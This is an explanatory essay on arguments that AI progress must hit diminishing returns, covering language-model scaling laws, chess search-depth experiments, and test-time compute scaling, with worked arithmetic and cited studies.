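# Arguments that AI progress must slow down, and what the evidence showed

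## What a diminishing-returns argument claims

An input has diminishing returns when each added unit of it yields less output than the unit before. The textbook case in economics is a farm with a fixed amount of land, where the tenth labourer adds less to the harvest than the first did. People have reasoned the same way about artificial intelligence for about seventy years, arguing that searching further ahead in a game, training on more text, building larger models, having a system learn from its own output, or setting AI to work on AI research would soon stop producing worthwhile gains. They often argued this before anyone had measured how output responds to the input.

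A saturation argument here means a claim, made from general reasoning before measurement, that adding more of some input must soon stop producing gains that matter. Some of these arguments were right and some were wrong. Many were right about one thing but wrong about the thing people cared about, mostly because "diminishing returns" covers several claims, any of which can be true without the others.

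### Four claims under one name

People who invoke diminishing returns in AI may mean any of the following:

- Each added unit of the input yields less than the one before. This is diminishing returns in the strict sense.
- Output has a plateau, a level that no amount of the input will exceed.
- Progress per year slows down.
- Results fall short of the curve that researchers had already fitted to earlier results.

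The strict claim is usually true, but it does not imply a plateau. Suppose the first unit adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Returns shrink forever, yet the total eventually passes any number. If the additions are instead 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. After three terms the totals are 1.83 and 1.75, so someone looking at early results could easily mistake one sequence for the other.

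Diminishing returns don't necessarily slow progress, because the supply of the input can grow. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examines transistor density on computer chips, which grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century. The industry kept up that pace by adding researchers, eventually needing more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, which the paper defines as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by about 6.8% a year.

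Diminishing returns along a fitted curve are different from results that fall short of the curve. In November 2024, amid press reports that AI training had hit a wall, the economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib that language models face severe diminishing returns to more data. The writer gwern replied in the comments that developers had known this from the start, had measured it in detail, and were using the measured curves to design their models. Gwern thought the reports were news only if the latest models had done worse than those curves predicted. In the short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, gwern says this shortfall is what people really mean by the phrase. If so, the headlines were not about the textbook concept, and evidence for either one was not evidence for the other.

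### Test loss and scaling laws

Much of the modern evidence concerns language models, which are usually measured by test loss, their average prediction error on text from outside their training data. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 means p was typically about 5%, and a loss of 1.8 means it was typically about 17%.

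A scaling law is a fitted curve relating test loss to model size, amount of data or computing power ("compute"). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found that loss fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about −0.050. "Law" is too strong a word, because the slope can differ from one range to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, therefore treats such a curve as a local empirical model.

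No model can drive test loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) recounts Claude Shannon's estimate that a letter of printed English carries about 1 bit of information, out of a possible 4.8, and adds that later work with language models confirmed it. That bit is irreducible loss, the part of test loss that even a perfect model would have. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves but wrote that the curves must eventually level off for this reason.

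Later fits include the floor explicitly. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, used

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. Their value for E was 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, refitted the same formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They traced much of the disagreement to an optimiser that had stopped too early in the original fit. So two groups with largely the same data put the floor in noticeably different places, and a plateau deduced from such a fit deserves matching caution.

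A fitted curve can include a loss floor that isn't a real limit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress and then rebuild the internal activity of a language model. The researchers expected no irreducible loss, because a large enough network can rebuild its input perfectly, but their curves fit substantially worse without a term for it. They had a hypothesis about the cause but no full explanation.

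### The shapes of the curves

Four shapes cover nearly all the cases. In the formulas, x is the input, y is an output where higher is better, and L is a loss where lower is better.

| Curve | Formula | What ten times the input does | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | y = a + b·log₁₀(x) | Adds b, every time | None |
| Power law | L = A·x^(−α) | Multiplies L by 10^(−α), every time | None short of zero loss |
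| Power law with a floor | L = L∞ + A·x^(−α) | Multiplies the part above L∞ by 10^(−α) | L∞ |
| S-curve | y = K / (1 + (m/x)^s) | A lot near x = m, little far from it | K |

All four have diminishing returns, the S-curve at the latest once it is past its steep part. Calendar time appears in none of them.

Any test scored in per cent has a ceiling at 100, so a logarithmic curve can fit its scores only over a limited range. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses the example of OpenAI's o1 model, whose accuracy on a mathematics contest rose in a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. That line has to bend before it reaches 100%, and the bend would show only that few questions remained that the model could not answer.

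Games have a scale without that ceiling. Elo is a rating system, invented for chess, in which a fixed difference in points means a fixed expected score between two players, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of about 64%. Leads of 200, 300 and 400 points give 76%, 85% and 91%. If a program gains 100 Elo points with every doubling of its computing power, its score against a fixed opponent of initially equal strength rises by 14 percentage points, then 12, then 9, then 6. The returns to each doubling shrink when measured by score but hold steady when measured by rating. Elo ratings are also limited, because they compare players within a pool and do not measure absolute skill.

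### Falling returns and steady progress

With the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. Forethought points out that in most of computer science, a problem whose resource requirements grew this steeply would be considered intractable.

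If compute grows fourfold a year, each year multiplies loss by 4^(−0.05), or 0.933, a fall of about 7%. Starting from 3.0, loss reaches 2.80 after one year and 1.50 after ten. Between the first year and the tenth, the return on each added unit of compute falls by a factor of nearly half a million, but the yearly percentage gain stays the same. In absolute terms, the yearly gain shrinks from 0.20 to 0.11, a mild slowdown. A fourfold rate is realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in compute for training frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, which on this curve would cut loss by nearly 8% a year.

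The steadiness comes entirely from the growth of the input. If compute instead rose each year by an amount equal to its starting level, loss would fall by 3.4% in the first year and by 0.5% in the tenth. Predicting a slowdown from a power law therefore requires a prediction about the supply of compute, which depends on efficiency as well as budgets. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, models loss over calendar time and allows the efficiency of chips and software to grow. With Lu's formula and an exponent of 0.063, ten years of constant spending cut the part of the loss above the floor by 14% if efficiency stays the same and by 31% if it doubles every 16 months. Lu takes the 16-month figure from a measurement of image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019, so it illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for language models.

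How much adding a floor changes the results depends on the exponent used with it. The table again assumes fourfold yearly growth and starts every curve at 3.0.

| Years | Compute relative to start | No floor, exponent 0.05 | Floor 1.8, exponent 0.05 | Floor 1.8, exponent 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.73 |
| 5 | about 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.65 | 2.14 |
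| 10 | about 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 1.90 |

The last column shows the realistic case, in which loss has a floor. Researchers fit the floor and the exponents together, and Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents for model size and data combine into a compute exponent of about 0.18. Loss then drops by 0.27 in the first year and by only 0.03 in the tenth, though the part above the floor still shrinks by 22% every year.

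The column with a floor and the column without one stay within about 3% of each other for the first five years, while compute grows a thousandfold. After that they diverge, and only the one with a floor levels off. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) explain in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* why such different curves can look alike. At any point, the apparent exponent equals the true exponent times the share of the loss that lies above the floor. In the example, the apparent exponent starts at about 0.07 (0.18 × 0.4) and ends near 0.01.

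Succi and colleagues accept that loss keeps falling as models grow, but conclude that exponents this small make scaling unsustainable in energy terms, with or without a floor on the loss. Their arithmetic is right, but the conclusion also assumes that efficiency gains will not keep pace and that a small drop in loss is worth little. The second assumption is doubtful. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then adapted them to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law even where the generative loss had nearly reached its floor. At least for images, the last small reductions in loss apparently reflected much of the useful content the models learned.

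### Reasoning ahead of measurement

An argument is a priori, as the term is used here, when its premises come from general considerations and nobody has yet measured the curve it describes. Sumner's post on Econlib gives an example. A person who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books knows a good deal of economics. After reading a hundred more, they would not know ten times as much, and Sumner doubts they would know even twice as much. By the same reasoning, language models should also show diminishing returns.

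Other a priori arguments are more mathematical. Succi and colleagues use one from Sharma and Kaplan that derives the slope of a scaling law from geometry. If the data really vary along d independent directions, dividing that space into small cubes of side s takes N = s^(−d) cubes. When a flat piece approximates a smooth target inside each cube, the squared error shrinks as s^4, and hence as N^(−4/d). With more than 40 such directions, the exponent is below 0.1. The derivation gives diminishing returns, and fairly severe ones, before anyone trains a model, but it doesn't show how fast N will grow.

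Nearly every argument of this type has a held-fixed condition, meaning it assumes that something (the algorithm, the data, the measure) will stay the same while one input grows. The condition is part of the economic law of diminishing returns, which concerns adding one input while the others stay constant. Sumner's example holds fixed the reader, the way of reading and the kind of book. People also hold things fixed because they can work out in advance what more of a known input will do to a known method, but can hardly work out what an unknown method will do.

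The condition alone can produce a plateau. In the formula above, with the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, if the training data stays at ten billion tokens while the model grows without limit, loss can never fall below 2.28. With a hundred billion tokens, the limit is 2.01. Each limit applies only while the amount of data stays fixed. Kaplan and colleagues reported the same pattern. Loss improved predictably when model size and data grew together, but returns diminished when either one was held fixed.

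Methods also change. On Epoch AI's composite index of model capabilities, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. A forecaster who extrapolated from the older kind of model could have predicted its progress correctly and still underestimated progress at the frontier.

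### How to score such an argument

To judge a saturation argument fairly, we need to know what it predicted, over what range of the input, on what measure, and which of its premises held. The premises matter because a forecast can come true by luck, or fail even though most of the reasoning behind it was sound.

Kaplan and colleagues made a prediction that fits this format. They estimated that efficient training needed data to grow only as about the 0.27 power of compute. At some point, that would be too little data to reach the test loss implied by their compute trend. They therefore predicted that the trend would break at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, when test loss would be about 1.7. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day.

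The premise that language has irreducible randomness, so the curve must flatten somewhere, still holds, but Hoffmann and colleagues contradicted the premise used to predict where. They trained over 400 models and found that data should grow as about the 0.5 power of compute, which removes nearly all of the collision. Their floor of 1.69 is close to 1.7, but the agreement is weak evidence because the two groups used different texts and split them into tokens differently.

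Sumner wrote on Econlib that the advance to some form of superintelligence may come more slowly than some of its proponents expect. This forecast can't be checked because it gives no range or measure, and one commenter objected that almost any belief is less extreme than somebody else's. After reading gwern's reply, Sumner wrote that the scepticism "may have been correct, but perhaps for the wrong reason."

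## Searching deeper in chess and other games

Chess was the first long test of the saturation argument. A chess program chooses moves by searching ahead, and researchers could deepen the search one ply at a time. A ply is one move by one player, so a six-ply search covers three moves by each side. The argument against ever-deeper search had two premises. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine, so the computation required grows exponentially with depth. Each extra ply should also change the choice of move less often than the one before, so its value should decline.

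### The combinatorial explosion

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains a well-known early statement of the premise about the computation required. Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned this review of AI from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, which was that researchers had failed to account for the "combinatorial explosion". This is the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine items as the number of items increases. He reported that in automated theorem proving it was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

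Lighthill recommended chess programs as a guide to the prospects of machine intelligence, and he found their results discouraging. The best programs played at the level of county club players in England, and masters beat them easily. Computers calculated several orders of magnitude faster than people, but the number of possible positions was so large that this speed wouldn't necessarily let them win. He named no depth or date at which the programs would stop improving, so his remarks on chess can't be scored as a forecast.

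The programs he described chose moves by minimax. Such a program generates the possible lines of play to a set depth and scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula that weighs features such as material and the safety of the king. It then works backwards, taking the highest score among the available moves on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the program. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, six plies produce 35^6, or 1.8 billion, final positions. A seventh ply raises that to 64 billion.

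A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the final choice. At best, it cuts the six-ply total to about 86,000. The total still grows exponentially, but each further ply multiplies it by only about six (the square root of 35). Schaeffer (2001) notes in *A Gamut of Games* that most strong programs come close to this best case.

### Belle against itself

The premise about value rested on intuition. Heinz (2000) remarks in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that almost everybody seemed to agree with it. Ken Thompson was the first to test it with matches between copies of one program, his chess machine Belle, which was then the computer world champion. The copies differed only in search depth, so any systematic difference in results had to come from depth.

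In 1982 Thompson published the results of five 20-game matches between versions of his chess program that searched one ply apart, covering depths from 3 to 8 plies. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, and the gain did not taper off with depth. A year later he and Joe Condon published the results of a 300-game tournament among six versions searching 4 to 9 plies. The average gain there was 217 points per ply.

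These gains fitted a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Monty Newborn, who had suggested that doubling a program's speed added about 100 rating points. If searching one more ply takes 5.5 times as long, it requires about two and a half doublings of speed and should add about 250 points. Ratings therefore rose steadily as computing effort grew exponentially. The computer scientist Ed Felten later used this relation to argue against an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving AI.

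Thompson expected the line to flatten eventually. Looking back in 2005, he said that his data came from the steep part of the curve and couldn't show where it leveled off. He had roughly calculated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would play at about world-championship strength.

Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own machines. Two of them varied speed or thinking time instead of depth.

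| Published | Program | Range | Average Elo gain | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 plies | 246 per ply | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 plies | 217 per ply | 20 |
| 1988 | TechMate | time | 156 per doubling | 32 to 1,367 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 plies | 195 per ply | 16 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 plies | 232 per ply | 16 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | speed | 109 per doubling | 50 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 plies | 228 per ply | 20 |
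| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 plies | about 200 per ply | 80 |

The details varied by program. In the 1983 Belle ratings and those of Hitech, the gains from deeper search seemed to taper from about 6 plies. Zugzwang's gains did not taper over nine doublings of speed, and The Turk's scores rose with depth from 6 plies onwards.

### Too few games

Heinz showed that these matches were too short to distinguish a taper from chance. If the deeper version scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of w is about √(w(1−w)/n). A 15–5 result in a 20-game match suggests a lead of 191 Elo, but the 95% interval runs from about 40 to about 480, which is too wide to detect any plausible taper between one ply and the next. With the same scoring rate over 1,000 games, the interval narrows to 167–217.

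*Self-Play Experiments Revisited* (Heinz, 2000) applied this kind of analysis to the published experiments in chess, checkers and Othello, and found that none of them showed diminishing returns with confidence. Heinz estimated that experimenters needed 400 games per program version to show that returns diminished, and at least 1,000 to measure by how much. The samples were also too small to show that returns were constant, so people had debated the question for nearly two decades without enough data to settle it.

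### Counting changed moves

In 1985 Newborn studied the effect of search depth without playing games. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and recorded when its choice of best move changed from one depth to the next. He assumed that a move found at a greater depth is usually better, so frequent changes would mean large gains in strength. His results correlated closely with Thompson's.

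Hyatt and Newborn (1997) repeated the test with Hyatt's program Crafty, searching 347 positions to 14 plies. Between 9 and 14 plies, each additional ply still changed the chosen move in about 15% to 17% of the positions, and the rate hardly fell. Heinz (1998) found similar results with his program DarkThought, which changed its move in 16% of searches at 11 to 14 plies. When he later extended the searches to 16 plies, the rate was still about 15%.

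The premise that deeper searches change fewer moves holds at shallow depths. In *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, DarkThought changed its chosen move in 51% of 106 opening positions at the third ply and 17% at the seventh. The rate then rose to 25% at the eighth ply and 29% at the tenth.

Even if deeper search keeps changing the program's choice of move at a steady rate, its strength may not rise steadily, because the later changes may matter less. *Experimental Results* (Heinz, 1999) describes positions where several good moves have nearly equal scores and keep replacing one another as the depth increases. Each switch counts as a change but will rarely decide a game. Still, 30% to 50% of the new best moves were ones that the program had not preferred at any shallower depth, so the deeper searches were not just alternating between earlier choices. Measuring how much these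 new moves improved the program's strength required playing games.

### The Fritz 6 experiment

Heinz then ran a self-play experiment large enough to settle the matter for one leading commercial program, Fritz 6. He played seven matches, 14,650 games in all, between versions set to search depths one ply apart. The versions kept their usual selective search, so they searched some lines deeper than the nominal setting. To check that the openings were fair, he also played a match of 2,500 games between identical copies, in which White scored 51.4%.

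The last column of the table gives the Elo gains after Heinz had extended every match to 3,000 games.

| Plies | Games | Won by deeper version | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain | Elo gain, completed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 134 |
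| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 115 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 92 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half between the 7 v 6 match and the 12 v 11 match. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the gains at 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those at 6 to 8. In *Self-Play* (2003), Haworth recalculated the significance from the completed matches and found that Heinz had been too cautious. Using every second match, he put the certainty of a decline above 99.9%. Differences between neighbouring matches were less certain, and the data did not show whether the advantage of an extra ply would eventually reach zero.

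The decline began at 8 plies, a depth the Belle matches had already covered. If other programs behaved like Fritz, experimenters found the decline so late partly because they had played too few games to notice it.

It was also modest. The completed gains add up to 890 Elo between 5 and 12 plies. If every ply had been worth as much as the first, the total would have been 1,113, so the taper removed about a fifth. (Self-play may exaggerate both totals.)

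Meanwhile, IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in May 1997, while examining 200 million positions a second. It typically searched about 12 plies in full, near the depth that Thompson had guessed, and followed some lines much further. Its designers had also expanded the evaluation function from about 6,400 features to over 8,000 after losing to Kasparov the year before, so depth wasn't the only improvement. But the general argument had never included a reason why the curve should flatten below the level of the best humans, so even a correct prediction of diminishing returns was no basis for predicting who would win.

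### Checkers, Othello and the quality of play

Diminishing returns seemed to appear sooner in other games. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) report in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that additional plies brought decreasing benefits in checkers and Othello, while a chess program searching one ply deeper kept scoring roughly 80%. They argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs searching up to 9 plies made so many errors that an extra ply always had plenty to correct, which hid the effect. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) therefore called the straight-line results in chess misleading in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*.

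Heinz doubted that the contrast between the games was real, because the checkers and Othello matches were also too short. The checkers programmer Martin Fierz took a similar view of the experiments with Chinook, the leading checkers program. In the forum post *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) recalled that 40-game matches had left error margins of 5 or 6 percentage points. But he had repeated the experiment himself and thought that the conclusion was correct.

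Checkers also produced a clearer forecast, after the world champion, Marion Tinsley, beat the program Chinook by four wins to two in August 1992. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded that current brute-force techniques alone would not be enough to defeat human champions at games as complex as checkers. Chinook took the man-machine title in 1994, but only after Tinsley withdrew from a rematch because of illness, so the forecast was never cleanly tested. Even a full victory might not have refuted it, because Chinook relied on databases of solved endgames as well as deep search, and the forecast was about brute force alone.

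The hidden-error explanation has held up fairly well. Guid and Bratko (2007) had three chess programs analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that how the gains from deeper search tapered off depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function and how favourable the position was, and to a lesser extent on the phase of the game and the material left on the board. Chess therefore had no single curve that a person could have deduced from the rules.

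Later matches fit the same pattern. In October 2021 Stockfish 14, then the strongest chess program, played against copies of itself that had half as much time. It gained 38 Elo when its time doubled from one second a move to two, and 24 Elo when it doubled from eight seconds to sixteen. Fruit 2.1, an older program rated about 1,000 points lower, gained 121 and 112 Elo from the same doublings. The weaker program still had many mistakes to correct, and its gain from extra time barely fell over the whole range.

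### Better search or more draws

Stockfish 14 drew between 83% and 89% of those games, while Fruit drew between 36% and 44%. So a second possible reason for the taper is that strong chess players may draw most of their games against each other, which leaves the better player few chances to show its advantage.

The completed Fritz matches show both effects. In the 6 v 5 match, the deeper version won 4.2 games for each one it lost. The ratio peaked at 5.6 in the next match, but at 10 v 9 it was 4.2 again. The Elo gain still fell from 159 at 6 v 5 to 115 at 10 v 9, purely because draws became more common. At 11 and 12 plies the ratio dropped to about 3, so by then the extra ply also helped less in decisive games.

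Modern programmers can separate the two causes by comparing games from balanced openings with games from unbalanced ones, which favour one side enough to make a draw less likely. The programs play each unbalanced opening twice, with colours reversed, to keep the match fair. Stockfish 17, released in 2024, played Stockfish 14 from both kinds of opening, in matches of 35,840 game pairs each. Stockfish 14 first had the same time as Stockfish 17, then four times as much, then eight times as much. The drop in Stockfish 17's lead measures how much the extra time helped Stockfish 14.

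| Starting time per game | Openings | Elo per doubling, first two doublings | Elo from third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 62 | 59 |
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 49 | 26 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 38 | 42 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 26 | 12 |

The third doubling was worth about half as much as each of the first two when games started from balanced openings, and about the same as each of them when games started from unbalanced openings. The programs and time limits were identical, so the difference between the rows must come from the openings.

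Even from unbalanced openings, the average value of a doubling tapered from 61 Elo in the shorter games to 39 in the longer ones. But ordinary Elo counts the pairs of games that the two sides split evenly. Stockfish's testers also use a scale that compares only the pairs one side won with the pairs it lost. On that scale, the value of a doubling fell by only 15% to 20% from the shorter games to the longer ones, whichever openings the programs used. Most of the apparent taper at the top of modern chess therefore seems to come from draws, with a smaller part from the search.

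This also explains why an old prediction failed. In the 1990s some people expected that once top programs could search 14 plies, every game between them would be drawn. By 2021 Stockfish 14 averaged more than 28 nominal plies on a single processor core, and it still lost games to copies of itself that had more time.

### Changing the program

In self-play matches, only the program's search depth or thinking time increases. Outside these experiments, programmers kept rewriting both the search and the evaluation function.

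Better pruning greatly reduced the work needed to search deeper. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined 121 billion positions to reach a nominal depth of 49 plies, while Stockfish 17 needed 357 million, about 338 times fewer. Averaged over the whole search, each ply multiplied the newer program's work by about 1.5. That growth is still exponential, so the first premise still holds, but going from 30 to 40 plies multiplied the count by only 6.6, slightly more than a single extra ply did for Belle. This comparison somewhat overstates the modern program's advantage, because it reaches such depths by skipping most of the moves that a full-width search would examine.

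Learned evaluation let chess programs get more information from each position. Lighthill had credited the modest success of early chess programs mainly to the human skill that went into their evaluation functions, and he noted that learning programs were not then considered applicable to chess. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, introduced a small neural network trained to evaluate positions. In very fast games it was 174 to 217 Elo stronger than its predecessor, depending on the openings. The previous release had gained about 30 Elo, and the next gained about 70. The software kept improving, and by 2024 Stockfish 14, then three years old, needed about sixteen times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in games that started at 60 seconds.

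In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained agents of many sizes with the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and varied how much each agent searched during play. An agent trained with ten times as much computing power could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much during play, until there was hardly any search left to remove. Testing only one trained agent would show the gains from more search but miss the gains from more training.

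For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games that Stockfish 16 had annotated with evaluations. The network scored each legal move and played the best one without looking ahead. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, a grandmaster's level, but only about 2300 against other programs. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish had searched extensively to produce the evaluations.

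## Letting language models think longer

Developers can give a language model the equivalent of a deeper search by spending more computing power when the trained model answers a question. The computing power used at this stage is called inference compute, as opposed to training compute. The saturation argument is that a model's parameters no longer change after training, so extra computation can only rearrange the knowledge it already has, and the useful rearrangements should soon run out.

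The premise about fixed parameters is true, and admirers of the method have described it similarly. The programmer Simon Willison quoted an analysis of OpenAI's o3 model that calls its method a form of "test-time knowledge recombination". But the premise alone doesn't show that gains run out fast, because working out the consequences of fixed knowledge can take any amount of computing. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move can still take an enormous search.

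Developers can use inference compute in two main ways. They can have the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, so that each step builds on earlier ones. Or they can run the model many times on the same question and pick one of the answers, a method called repeated sampling.

### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

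1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. The first attempt adds one percentage point and the hundredth adds 0.37, so returns on a single problem diminish from the start.

A test that mixes easy and hard problems behaves differently. For example, a test could have five equally sized groups of problems, with p at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

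| Attempts per problem | Chance of solving a problem with p = 1% | Share of the mixed test solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 35% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 75% |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points, because the model starts solving a harder group of problems as fewer in an easier group remain unsolved. The score is therefore close to a straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

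Real tests show the same contrast. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined a family of small models on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell only as a power law, k^(−b). They proved that this happens when the density of problems whose single-attempt success rate, p, is near 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The returns to more attempts depend on how many very hard problems the test contains, which nobody can deduce from the model's fixed knowledge.

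The mathematics data came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. For one very small model, coverage of a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 0.27% to 57%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

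Extra attempts with a weaker model could even save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, compared with 24% for $39 with one attempt per issue by GPT-4o.

Missing knowledge did sometimes limit what repeated sampling could achieve. The same family of small models solved none of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models' training data contained too little code.

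### Finding the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, but a user still has to find that sample. Developers can run tests on software, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, but most questions have no such automatic check.

Brown and colleagues also tested mathematics problems without an automatic way to check answers. When they went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried picking the final answer by majority vote, with a model trained to score answers, and with both combined, but the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote cannot find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, because wrong answers outvote it. Performance reached a plateau because of the selection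 methods, while the model kept producing correct answers to more of the problems.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code.

### Longer chains of reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. The straight-line chart mentioned earlier came from this announcement and showed results on AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. The chart's compute axis had no numbers, so readers could not calculate how much compute a given gain required.

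The accompanying scores show how much the method mattered. With one answer per problem, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME and o1 scored 74.4%. A majority vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o to only 13.4% and o1 to 83.3%. Anyone who had tested extra inference compute by giving GPT-4o more votes would have seen small gains and might reasonably have predicted little more. That prediction would have assumed no change in how the model had learned to use the compute.

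A month earlier, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, had studied which problems benefit from longer thinking. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 to revise their own answers, and trained a separate model to score each step of a solution and guide a search. They sorted 500 mathematics questions into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved them. Easier questions gained more from revising one answer, while harder ones often needed several independent approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty took about a quarter of the compute to match the standard approach, which picks the best of many samples.

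Snell and colleagues also compared a small model given extra inference with a model about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions, which it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and more training was the better use of compute. They had expected this because they thought inference would help most when a model already had the basic knowledge and the hard part was drawing conclusions from it. The saturation argument held for the hardest questions, at least with the methods of 2024.

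The boundary moved when researchers improved those methods. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen method for using inference compute, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

Which method is more efficient also depends on whether a user wants to save tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer chains needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy in mathematics. But sampling could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, because a computer can generate many separate samples at once but must generate a chain one token at a time.

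### How far the curve continues

A single model's scores do tend to level off as it reasons for longer. ARC Prize publishes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that most people find easy. Its *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* draws a line through each model's scores at increasing levels of reasoning, and these lines typically flatten.

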